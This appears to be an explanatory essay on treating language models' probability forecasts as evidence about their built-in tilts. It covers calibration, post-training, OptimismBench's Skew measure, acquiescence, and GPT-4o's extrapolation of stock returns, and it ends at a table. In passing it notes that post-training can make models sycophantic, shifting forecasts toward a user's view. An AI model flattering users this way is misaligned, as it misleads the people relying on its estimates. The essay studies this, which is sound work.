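# Reading language model forecasts as evidence about the model

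## What a forecast can reveal about the model that makes it

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a document. They will also give a probability for a future event when asked. Most people who ask want to know about the event, but some researchers collect these forecasts to learn about the model. For example, they may want to find out whether it leans towards good news or one political party, and at what stage of its development that lean arose.

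In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) asked several models whether ships would make more than 225 transits of the Panama Canal in a certain week. They also gave the models stored search results, which included the canal's own caps, and these allowed at most 226 transits. The answer would therefore be yes only if the canal filled every slot. Three of the models still put the chance at between 43% and 60%. The price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, implied 6%.

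The 60% forecast rated a full canal more likely than not, which was a bad estimate. It is also evidence about the model, because it shows that something kept the answer near the middle of the scale even though the text supplied almost ruled the event out. Tao and colleagues classify the case as misreading, since the models had the fact and gave it too little weight, but this doesn't explain why they did so. The models may drift to 50% whenever a question looks hard, lean towards yes, or handle small differences between large numbers badly, and a single answer is consistent with all three explanations.

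The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecast as an estimate of an event's probability given the information available before a set time. By that definition, a forecast should depend only on the question and the information, and research on the model studies what else affects it. An elicited forecast is the probability or quantity a model states when asked about an uncertain outcome. A disposition is a tendency to answer in a certain direction that persists across questions and wordings. Some researchers call the stated number the model's belief. Here "belief" means only that number, and whether the number deserves the name is a question for later.

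### From training text to a number

Developers build a model in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which can only continue text. At each position in a document, the base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. All of the base model's information comes from this text, including any slant. If newspapers cover product launches more than quiet cancellations, for example, the model may overestimate how common launches are. The text contains little or nothing from after the training cutoff, so a question about a later event requires a forecast, while a question about an earlier one may require only recall. Researchers use the term "lookahead bias" for cases where a model appears to forecast well because its training text included the outcome.

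Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why base models become calibrated on many questions as a side effect of training on text. Suppose a model, sampled repeatedly, gives its most frequent answer 70% of the time on some group of questions, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving a little probability away from that answer would lower the model's training error, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument works only if the model has an estimate, before it produces the first word, of how likely it is to give each answer. The argument should therefore fail when the model reasons step by step, because the answer then depends on reasoning the model has not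 yet produced.

Tests on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters supported this. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but instruction-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step were not. The tests used questions with known answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the share of its repeated answers that agreed. So the argument does not directly cover a percentage that a model writes out about next year's election.

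Post-training uses example answers, human preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant, and it can also change the model's probabilities. If the people who rate answers prefer an encouraging tone, the model may also give more encouraging percentages. If they prefer agreement, the model may become sycophantic, shifting its forecasts further towards the user's view than that view justifies as evidence.

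The prompt can also affect a forecast. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and AI systems, gave 65 of its own bots the same prompt. It asked them to write down the outcome if nothing changes, then a scenario that leads to no and one that leads to yes, and told them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Because the bots share a prompt, their ranking is a fair comparison of the models. But when one of them gives a sudden change only a 5% chance, part of that caution may come from the prompt rather than the model.

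Finally, software draws the answer token by token from the model's probabilities, so one prompt can produce 55% on one run and 65% on the next. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaged ten runs of a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and cut its error score by 6.6% on the same questions. For a second model, which they trained to correct the first, they avoided drawing an answer by comparing the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" directly instead of using a written percentage.

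### How well models forecast in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard question sets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in the summer of 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute acknowledges that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison extrapolates from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, calls this a fundamental flaw in *Not So Fast* and adds that models have not matched its forecasters in client work, though the sample is small. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more direct contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per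 question, a margin well within chance and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

These leading systems are pipelines. The one at the top of ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse the reasoning before producing a final number. Its forecasts are therefore evidence about the whole pipeline. ForecastGym shows how much the components around a model matter. It stores what four search services returned while each question was still open and replays those results later, so that one component can change while the rest stay fixed. Switching the search service changed one model's error score by up to 0.043, which is more than the 0.027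 gap between the best and worst of four models given the same evidence.

Forecasts made without search are much less accurate, but they measure the model itself more cleanly. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six older models only the text of 3,000 market questions. On events after the models' training cutoffs, the four Claude models did only slightly better than a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened, and the smaller of two Qwen models did worse. Tao and colleagues withheld the search results from newer models and found that none beat a constant forecast of 50%. On those questions, the models' departures from 50% made their forecasts worse on average, so those departures are a good place to look for biases that have little basis in the facts.

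### A sum of influences

It helps to put the influences on a common scale. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)): zero at 50%, about +0.85 at 70% and −0.85 at 30%. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, which is one form of Bayes' rule. It also allows for the edges. A push of 0.5 takes a forecast from 50% to 62%, but from 95% only to 97%. As an illustration, one can then write:

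stated log-odds = evidence about the world + tilt from the training text + tilt from post-training + effect of the prompt + noise

Suppose the evidence on some question deserves 30%, or −0.85 in log-odds. The training text adds 0.3, post-training adds 0.5, a cautious prompt subtracts 0.2 and random sampling adds 0.1. The total is −0.15, so the model states 46%. A model with no tilt would state the same if the evidence deserved 46%, as would a model whose only defect was a prompt that added 0.7. A single forecast can't separate the five unknown terms, however large the error. In the canal case, the three models' forecasts were 2.5 to 3.2 above the market in log-odds, and almost any of the terms could account for that large gap.

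The influences on a real forecast may not simply add. For instance, post-training may change how strongly a model responds to a given prompt, and then neither effect has a size independent of the other. Overconfidence does not fit an additive model either, because it multiplies the log-odds. Doubling them turns 70% into 84% and 30% into 16%, but leaves the average forecast over a balanced set of questions unchanged.

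### Four comparisons that separate the terms

Researchers can compare many forecasts with their outcomes, check whether answers are coherent with each other, or change one detail of the prompt or one stage of training.

The first step is to compare the forecasts with the outcomes, which shows whether there is anything to explain. Suppose a model answers 200 independent questions with an average forecast of 60%, and 45% of the events happen. The share of events that happen varies by luck, with a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The gap of 15 points is about four standard errors, so luck is a poor explanation. This calculation depends on the questions being independent. If they fell into twenty groups of ten, and a single event decided all the answers in each group, the standard error would be about 11 points and luck could easily explain the gap. ForecastGym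 guards against this by allowing at most one question per real-world event.

A reader cannot tell from the gap alone what caused it. Training text full of success stories would produce it, as would post-training that rewards encouragement or a prompt that asks for reasons the event might happen. A search tool that returned mostly press releases would also produce it, but then the fault would lie in the evidence the model received.

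An average can also hide errors that cancel. The usual score for single forecasts is the Brier score, the mean of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. In the canal case the event did not happen, so a forecast of 60% scored 0.36 and the market's 6% scored 0.0036. The score rewards honesty because, if the true chance is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q.

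Forecasters split the average Brier score further with the Murphy decomposition. One part measures miscalibration. Another, called resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate questions that end differently. A third depends only on how evenly the outcomes divide. A forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of events has perfect calibration and no resolution. The split can suggest why a score is poor. When Tao and colleagues averaged the forecasts of their four models, the result was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. That pattern fits missing information better than a general bias. A separate diagnosis of the worst cases supports this explanation. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts the models never received as to facts they misread. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, since events to which it gave about a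 5% chance happened 38% of the time.

Researchers can check forecasts for coherence the same day, because the checks don't require outcomes. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a candidate who is assigned a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one of these numbers is wrong whoever wins, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. They had their GPT-5.1 forecaster answer real questions along with reworded ones, including the opposite of each. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 100%, but the forecaster's sums missed by a root mean square of about 22 percentage points. Some of the incoherence was noise, since averaging ten runs removed about half of the violations among nested events, such as the two margins of victory, and about 42% of the violations among sets of outcomes that should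 sum to 100%.

Passing a coherence check is weaker evidence about a model than failing one. Suppose an event has an even chance of success and a model has a tilt of 0.5 towards good outcomes. The model states 62% for success and 38% for failure, which sum to 100%, so it passes despite the tilt. If the tilt is instead towards whichever outcome the question names, the model states 62% both times, and it fails because the sum is 124%. The check can therefore detect a tilt that depends on the question's wording but miss one that depends on the event itself. Making forecasts coherent also doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. One method Yuan and colleagues tried, which used a language model with no special training for the task, removed every violation but made the forecasts 4% less accurate.

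Changing one detail of the prompt isolates the effect of that detail, provided it carries no information about the event. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, added single sentences to short scenarios, for example that a founder has ten years of industry experience, and estimates rose by 13 to 15 points. A careful human forecaster would also raise the estimate, since experience is evidence, so the experiment measures how far one sentence moves the estimate but not how much of that movement is excessive. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a cleaner design. The model is given a question and a candidate answer and states how likely the answer is to be correct. The answer appears in the model's own earlier turn in one version and in the user's message in the other. Because the answer is the same, any difference in confidence must come from where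 it appears.

Researchers study a stage of training by comparing matched checkpoints, two versions of one model that differ only in that stage. When both get the same question and prompt, subtracting the base model's log-odds from the assistant's cancels the effects of the evidence, the training text and, if the effects are additive, the prompt. This leaves the effect of post-training plus noise, which shrinks when averaged over many questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual queries by their expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy among answers of similar confidence. Post-training raised this error from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and by almost as much in Llama-3.1-8B. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests whether the chat format, which base models never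 saw, explains the increase, and finds post-trained models significantly worse calibrated with or without it.

Those results concern facts, and they show a loss of calibration but not its direction. For probability judgments about uncertain outcomes, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven matched pairs and found that post-training made some model families more optimistic and others less optimistic. A result from one developer's model is therefore weak evidence about another developer's. The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, though it may include thousands of example answers and several rounds of rewards.

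A researcher who had the base model could ask it the same 200 questions with the same prompt. If its forecasts averaged 48%, post-training would account for 12 of the 15 points. Chance in how the events turned out would not affect the 12-point figure, because both versions forecast the same events. If the base model also averaged 60%, the researcher would look for the cause in the training text, the prompt and the evidence.

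## Asking separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure

Cho and Koshiyama combined coherence checks with matched checkpoints in OptimismBench to test whether language models lean towards good news. Besides the effects of post-training mentioned earlier, they found lasting differences between models. It is much less clear that these differences reflect optimism, because a thoroughly optimistic model can still score zero on their measure.

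### Sixty scenarios and two questions

The main test consists of 60 short scenarios, ten each on everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. In one, a university student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for a final exam, but some topics still feel less familiar than others. The model estimates the probability that the student passes in response to one prompt, and the probability that the student does not pass in response to a separate prompt that repeats the scenario. It answers each prompt five or ten times, each time giving a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning.

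Let s⁺ be the answer about success and s⁻ the answer about failure. The two are complementary events, so the answers should sum to 100. The score for a scenario, which Cho and Koshiyama call Skew, is

Skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

They average Skew over the scenarios and call a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the model's Skew on that scenario was 72 − 80 = −8. Its average Skew over all the scenarios was +10.0.

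Earlier researchers had used the same kind of pair but measured only the size of the error, and Cho and Koshiyama added its direction. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes a question about whether anyone will be revived from cryopreservation before 2200, along with its negation, and measures how far the two probabilities are from summing to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) rescales that gap to make it comparable with other kinds of inconsistency, but also leaves out whether the sum is above or below 1.

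Each of the sixteen models tested had an average Skew reliably different from zero. Fourteen scores were positive, ranging from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The two negative scores were for Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

These differences are stable. When Cho and Koshiyama gave seventeen models the scenarios in six languages, a model's score typically varied by 1.5 points between languages, while scores within one language varied by 7.2 points between models. Changing the instructions or the randomness of sampling did not reverse the direction for any model they tried. The choice of model explained about 35% of the variation in scores, and the topic of the scenario less than 4%. The scores may be smaller because of how the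 test was built. Cho and Koshiyama flagged any scenario whose two answers had a sum that missed 100 by more than 20 points on average, and reviewed it for lopsided wording. This was a sensible precaution, but it made the choice of scenarios depend on the quantity they wanted to measure.

Another fifteen items stated the probability outright or made it easy to calculate, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model reported the correct figure on these items, and the average offset was 0.00. So the models can subtract from 100, and the discrepancy appears only when they have to estimate the probability themselves.

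### Eleven models before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama then gave the same scenarios to eleven base models and to the post-trained version of each.

| Model | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
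| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The score fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family. Because the pairs are matched, the change must come from post-training. But post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, which this test requires. The prompt contained about a thousand tokens of instructions and required answers in a fixed, computer-readable format. The two larger Llama base models gave a usable answer only 58% to 63% of the time, and the Mistral base model 11%. Cho and Koshiyama report that the unusable Llama answers were unrelated to whether the question was about success or failure.

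Even a usable answer may have little to do with the scenario. A base model that wrote 33 every time would score −34, about the same as Llama-3.2-1B. If post-training only changed that number to 54, the score would rise to +8. We can't tell from the averages in the table whether this happened or the model changed how it judges exams and shop openings. We could tell from the individual answers, because a model that uses the scenario should give a low chance of failure wherever it gives a high chance of success.

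Cho and Koshiyama treat the pairs in a family as independent coin tosses, which gives a probability of 1 in 32 for five falls out of five and 1 in 16 for four rises out of four. But models from one developer share much of their post-training, so the four Llama pairs are closer to one observation of Meta's method than to four. The claim that post-training sets the sign of the bias is also too strong, since three of the five Qwen models kept the sign they had as base models. The table supports the weaker claim that post-training can move the score by tens of points, in a direction that differs between developers. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Alibaba rewarded truthfulness more and Meta helpfulness more, but have not tested this.

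### What Skew measures

The formula is easier to judge when rearranged:

Skew = s⁺ + s⁻ − 100

Skew treats success and failure the same way, so, like any coherence check, it can't distinguish a model that answers 80 for success and 20 for failure from one that answers 20 and 80. Both score 0. Cho and Koshiyama introduce their method with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. That model's Skew is −15, so it counts as pessimistic under their rule, even though it rates failure as very unlikely.

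A little algebra shows what is going on. Let t be the correct probability of success. Let o be the model's optimism, in points that it adds to success and takes away from failure, and let a be the points it adds to whichever outcome the question names. Then

s⁺ = t + o + a
s⁻ = (100 − t) − o + a

The two answers add up to 100 + 2a, so Skew = 2a and optimism cancels out. Their difference, s⁺ − s⁻ = 2t − 100 + 2o, includes optimism, but calculating o from it requires t, which nobody knows because the scenarios are invented.

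Optimism might affect only one of the two questions, and the sign of Skew would then depend on which one. Suppose the correct chance of success is 60%. A model that exaggerates success but is accurate about failure might answer 70 and 40, for a Skew of +10. A model that is accurate about success but underestimates failure might answer 60 and 30, for a Skew of −10. In one experiment, Cho and Koshiyama warned a model about optimism bias, which they described as overestimating positive outcomes and underestimating negative ones, two errors that push Skew in opposite directions.

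The cancellation is exact when the influences add up in percentage points. If they add up in log-odds, as assumed earlier, a constant lean of 0.5 towards the named outcome produces a Skew of 24 on a question where success would otherwise get 50%, but only 11 where it would otherwise get 88%. Two models with the same lean could therefore differ in Skew only because one gives more extreme estimates. Adding the log-odds of the two answers instead of the percentages would avoid this.

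Cho and Koshiyama also report the two parts of the score, which are how far the average answer to each question lies from 50. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, these are +7.3 for success and +5.8 for failure (elsewhere in the paper +6.7 and +6.4, with the same total), so on average it rated success at about 57% and failure at about 56%. They recognise that the model is inflating both answers and is not optimistic in the usual sense, but they still count it among the fourteen optimists.

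For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the halves are −6.6 and −1.1, and the paper concludes that the model underestimates opportunities and is nearly accurate about risks. This conclusion assumes that the correct answer is 50%, which the test does not establish. If the true chance of success in these scenarios were 43%, Sonnet would be right about success and would underestimate failure by 8 points.

Averaging s⁺ with 100 − s⁻ allows a better comparison, because it removes a and leaves t + o. All the models were given the same scenarios, so t is the same for each, and any difference in this average comes from how far they lean towards success. The last column below applies this to the six models for which Cho and Koshiyama report the halves, from a pilot with five runs per question.

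| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Success, after removing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Haiku is an optimist by Skew and Sonnet a pessimist, but both come out at 47%. Gemini Pro 3.1, also an optimist by Skew, has the lowest figure. The six models span 21 points on Skew but only 5 points here, which suggests that they differ much more in how they respond to a named outcome than in how hopeful they are. The same calculation on the eleven matched pairs would show whether post-training affects hopefulness at all.

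### Why the answers may not sum to 100

The obvious candidate for *a* is acquiescence, the tendency of people answering surveys to agree with a statement whatever it says. A forecaster with the same habit would rate any outcome in the question as likely. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, suspected this in twelve models from 2023. The models' forecasts on 31 tournament questions averaged 57%, but only 14 of the events (45%) happened. With 31 questions, the 45% has a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of 12 is weak evidence of any bias. They also did not ask the questions in reverse, and a lean towards good news or dramatic events could have produced the same gap.

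Braun (2025) tested for this bias directly in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* and did not find it. He took questions about legal texts that offered two options, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void, and reworded them as "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Models that tend to agree should choose "valid" more often in the first two rewordings than in the original. In English, all five models chose it less often. One Mistral model picked the second option 690 times out of 3,394 in the original two-option version and answered "no" 2,088 times in the plain yes/no version. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

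Braun concludes that the models favor the word "no" regardless of what it means. His counts for the "disagree" wording don't fit this well. In that wording, "no" corresponds to the first option, and all five models said "no" less often than they had chosen the first option in the neutral version. It is simpler to say that every one of these rewordings moved the models away from the option that had come first. Listing that option first in the neutral version may have made the models choose it more often. The models gave one-word answers about documents they were shown, so the results are weak evidence about percentages for uncertain events. They show that one can't assume models acquiesce because people do.

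The word "not" is a second possible explanation. The failure question in OptimismBench negates success, and a model that sometimes answered as if the "not" were missing would then give similar answers to both questions. If this happened a share m of the time, the two answers would sum on average to 100 + m(2t − 100), where t is the model's answer for success in percent. That sum is above 100 when success is likely and below 100 when it isn't. The form of the negation may also matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that a form such as "Is it not correct that...?" can itself invite agreement, and mostly uses "Is it false that...?" instead. OptimismBench avoids that problem by putting the "not" inside the outcome. Asking some questions with "fails" and others with "does not pass" would show how much the wording matters.

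Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, is a third explanation for probabilities that sum to more than 100%. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The judged probability of A as against B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. A more detailed description brings more evidence to mind, so "dies of heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" seems more likely than "dies of natural causes". When people judge several exclusive outcomes one at a time, each question specifies one outcome and groups the others together, so the total usually exceeds 100%.

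With only two outcomes, however, the two probabilities add up to s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), which is exactly 100%. The basic form of support theory therefore predicts a Skew of zero. To explain a positive Skew, it needs the further assumption that a description brings more evidence to mind when it is the subject of the question than when it is only the alternative.

The closest test on language models had mixed results. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models separately whether each of three labels applied to an item, when exactly one did. The probabilities from a model called Jev summed to 114% on average, as support theory would suggest, but those from Qwen3.8-27B summed to 71%.

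Even Jev's result has a duller explanation, which is hedging. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe judgments as if the forecaster drew N samples and combined them with a prior belief centred on 50%. A probability θ then becomes, on average,

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the pull towards 50%. With N = 10 and β = 1, 80% becomes 75% and 20% becomes 25%, and the sum is still 100%. Three exclusive outcomes, on the other hand, would sum to 13/12, or 108%. So hedging can produce a surplus over three labels but not over success and failure, unless the pull is towards some number other than 50. A pull towards 60, for example, would give most of the models in OptimismBench a positive score, and in practice it would be hard to tell from acquiescence.

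Whatever its cause, the incoherence weakens when the model sees both outcomes at once. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports that, for questions about dice, it practically disappeared when one prompt contained both an event and its complement and let a Gemma model reason before answering. The estimates also became more accurate. Because the prompt also allowed reasoning, pairing the outcomes may explain only part of the improvement.

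Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested how asking for probabilities separately affects their consistency. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, someone betting at those probabilities could pay 70 cents for a dollar on success and 15 cents for a dollar on failure, guaranteeing a 15-cent profit. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models for the chances that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, one range per prompt, and calculated the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. It ranged from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its complement in the same prompt lowered the profit, and asking about all fourteen ranges together brought it close to zero.

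GPT-OSS-120B was also tested in OptimismBench, where its Skew was +6.3. A guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents means that the sum of its answers about a stock event and its complement differed from 100 by at most 0.4 points on average. The stock prompts included sixty days of past returns, from which a model can count how often each range occurred, but the exam scenario included no such data. This fits the zero offset on items with stated rates and suggests that the surplus is largest where the model has the least information. An irrelevant note that the user's phone battery was at 70% also made GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts less coherent. Pulling every answer towards 70 would have this effect, but Andrews and Sarkar's measure can't confirm it because it doesn't show whether the paired answers total more or less than 100.

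### Ruling out flattery and surface effects

Cho and Koshiyama tried several changes to the prompt to show that the bias is a deeper property of the model. To rule out sycophancy, they replaced "a person" in the scenarios with "you" or with a close friend who asks for advice. This changed the results by under 2 points in the two models they tested. But none of these versions states what the user thinks, so the model has no opinion to defer to. Skew would also miss the most natural kind of flattery, because a model that encouraged the friend by raising the chance of success from 70 to 80 and lowering the chance of failure from 30 to 20 would have a skew of zero both times.

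Cho and Koshiyama gave the warning about optimism bias to only one model, GPT-5.4. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they say removed about a third of its Skew of +10.0. But the two numbers are on different scales. The average of s⁺ and s⁻ is 50 + Skew/2, so a fall of that size in this average would cut Skew by about 7. A Skew of +10 also implies an average of 55, so the 49.5 probably covers some other set of answers. They don't report the change in Skew itself. Skew could also stay the same even if a model followed the warning exactly, by lowering its estimates of success and raising those of failure.

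Changing the task had a much larger effect. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly the model would recommend a course of action and, separately, how strongly it would recommend the alternative. Six of the seven scores were now negative, and Llama 3.3-70B went from +13.1 to −69.6. Recommendations don't have to sum to 100, and an adviser who is lukewarm about both options, at 35 each, would score −30, so the negative scores may not reflect the caution about acting that Cho and Koshiyama infer from them. The result is more useful as evidence against acquiescence, because a model that gave a high number to anything the question named would have scored above zero here as well. If the lean is a disposition, it is a disposition in estimating probabilities and not a general habit of saying yes.

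### Testing for optimism with known outcomes

To measure optimism itself, researchers need desirable and undesirable events whose outcomes they know. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses such data about people. On the prediction market Manifold, users open markets about their own lives, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday, and others bet on them. The final prices of 6,150 of these markets implied that the named outcome would happen in 49.4% of them, but it happened in 45.0%.

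Acquiescence alone would make all named outcomes look too likely, while optimism alone would make the outcomes the person wanted look too likely and the rest too unlikely. Chen and colleagues found that prices were 4.6 points too high for wanted or neutral outcomes and 0.5 points too high for unwanted ones, such as falling ill or breaking a streak. In the notation above, o + a = 4.6 and a − o = 0.5, so a is about 2.6 points and o about 2.0. These figures are rough because only 294 markets named an unwanted outcome, and the 95% interval for their error runs from 3.4 points too high to 2.4 points too low. The difference between the two groups was no longer significant after Chen and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

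Nobody seems to have published the same test for language models. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a related one, in which models would estimate the chance of success of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from what was known at the start. It predicts that models will give high chances to trials that went on to fail, because journals favour positive results. The test should compare the average estimate with the success rate across all the trials, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give some failed trials a high chance. If the model is asked only about success, an inflated average could again come from acquiescence.

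*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) examines market questions about whether an army would capture a given territory, an outcome that is hardly good news. Only 3 of the 65 markets ended in a capture. Models without access to news leaned 2.0 points towards capture. Optimism is unlikely to explain this, but acquiescence could, and so could training text that contains more about offensives than about static front lines.

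A test for optimism would therefore include welcome and unwelcome events and ask about each one both ways. Asking both ways removes the effect of naming an outcome. Comparing welcome with unwelcome events removes any general tendency to expect that things will happen, leaving optimism. With 200 independent events of each kind, about half of which occur, luck in the outcomes gives the estimate of o a standard error of up to 2.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a tilt of 10 points, but detecting one as small as the tilt on Manifold would take well over a thousand events of each kind.

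## Stock forecasts, recent prices and fresh news

Forecasts of stock returns can be checked against what happened, unlike forecasts about the invented scenarios in OptimismBench. A return is the percentage change in a stock's value over some period, and researchers can give a model a list of past returns and ask for the next one. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It expected stocks that had recently done well to keep doing well, and its forecasts were too high on average. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, report what looks like the opposite fault in smaller models, which changed their forecasts too little after reading news. One model could have both faults, though the evidence that models react too little to news is much weaker.

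### Ranking ten stocks by last week's returns

The first experiment reused 1,283 contests from 2016 and 2017 on Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do in the coming week. GPT-4o received the last twelve weekly returns of the same ten stocks, without names or dates, and also ranked them. Chen and colleagues then fitted the regression

rank = constant + β₁ × latest week's return + β₂ × return the week before + … + β₁₂ × earliest return

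where 10 is the best rank. Each β shows how much a stock's rank rises with that week's return when the other eleven stay fixed. Across about 12,700 stock observations, β₁ was 38.8, so a stock with a return 10 points higher in the latest week ranked almost four places higher. The coefficient for the week before was only 2.9. For the average human ranking, the two figures were 12.6 and 2.3.

Extrapolation means expecting a recent movement to continue, and it is a mistake only if the movement tends not to continue. Finance researchers have known for decades that the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse slightly over short periods. In these contests, returns from the second, third and fourth most recent weeks showed this reversal. GPT-4o relied most on the latest week's return, which had no detectable relation to the next week's. It nearly copied last week's ranking, with each place higher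 in that ranking moving a stock up 0.91 places in the forecast. Its stated confidence in its forecasts averaged 73%.

A ranking shows the order of a model's forecasts but not how far apart they are. If GPT-4o had forecast that last week's best stock would beat the worst by a hundredth of a point, it would still have ranked them first and last. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the people knew which companies they were ranking and could read the news. But the lack of other information doesn't explain the model's reliance on the latest week. When Chen and colleagues added each company's size, share price and earnings to the prompt, β₁ stayed between 36 and 38.

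The tendency also persisted in other tests. Calling the same numbers quarterly changes in cash flow gave a β₁ of 39.5. In new contests, β₁ was 23.3 for months before GPT-4o's training cutoff and 25.6 for months after it, so memorised returns are an unlikely cause. Chen and colleagues also showed the model twelve monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and asked whether the market would rise (scored 1), stay level (0) or fall (−1) over the next six months. Over 438 months, the coefficient on the latest month was 9.2, compared with 10.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the twelve returns was significantly related to what the market did next.

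The most informative test used artificial returns with a known autocorrelation, which is the share of one month's departure from the average that carries over to the next. At +0.9, good months usually follow good months, and at −0.9, bad months usually follow good ones. One extra point of return this month implies about 4.2 extra points over the next six months in the first case and 0.2 points fewer in the second. The corresponding coefficient in GPT-4o's forecasts was 6.6 in the first case and 5.9 in the second. A series that alternates between good and bad months is hard to miss, even with only twelve numbers to go on. GPT-4o applied nearly the same rule to every series, which is good evidence of a disposition.

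### Expected returns and the range around them

To measure optimism, Chen and colleagues picked 50 months between 1926 and 2023 and ten stocks in each. They gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for each stock and asked for three numbers: the return it expected next month, a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The model gave 485 usable answers.

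| | GPT-4o | Past returns in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Low figure | −10.8% | −10.7% |
| Expected return | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| High figure | 10.3% | 14.1% |
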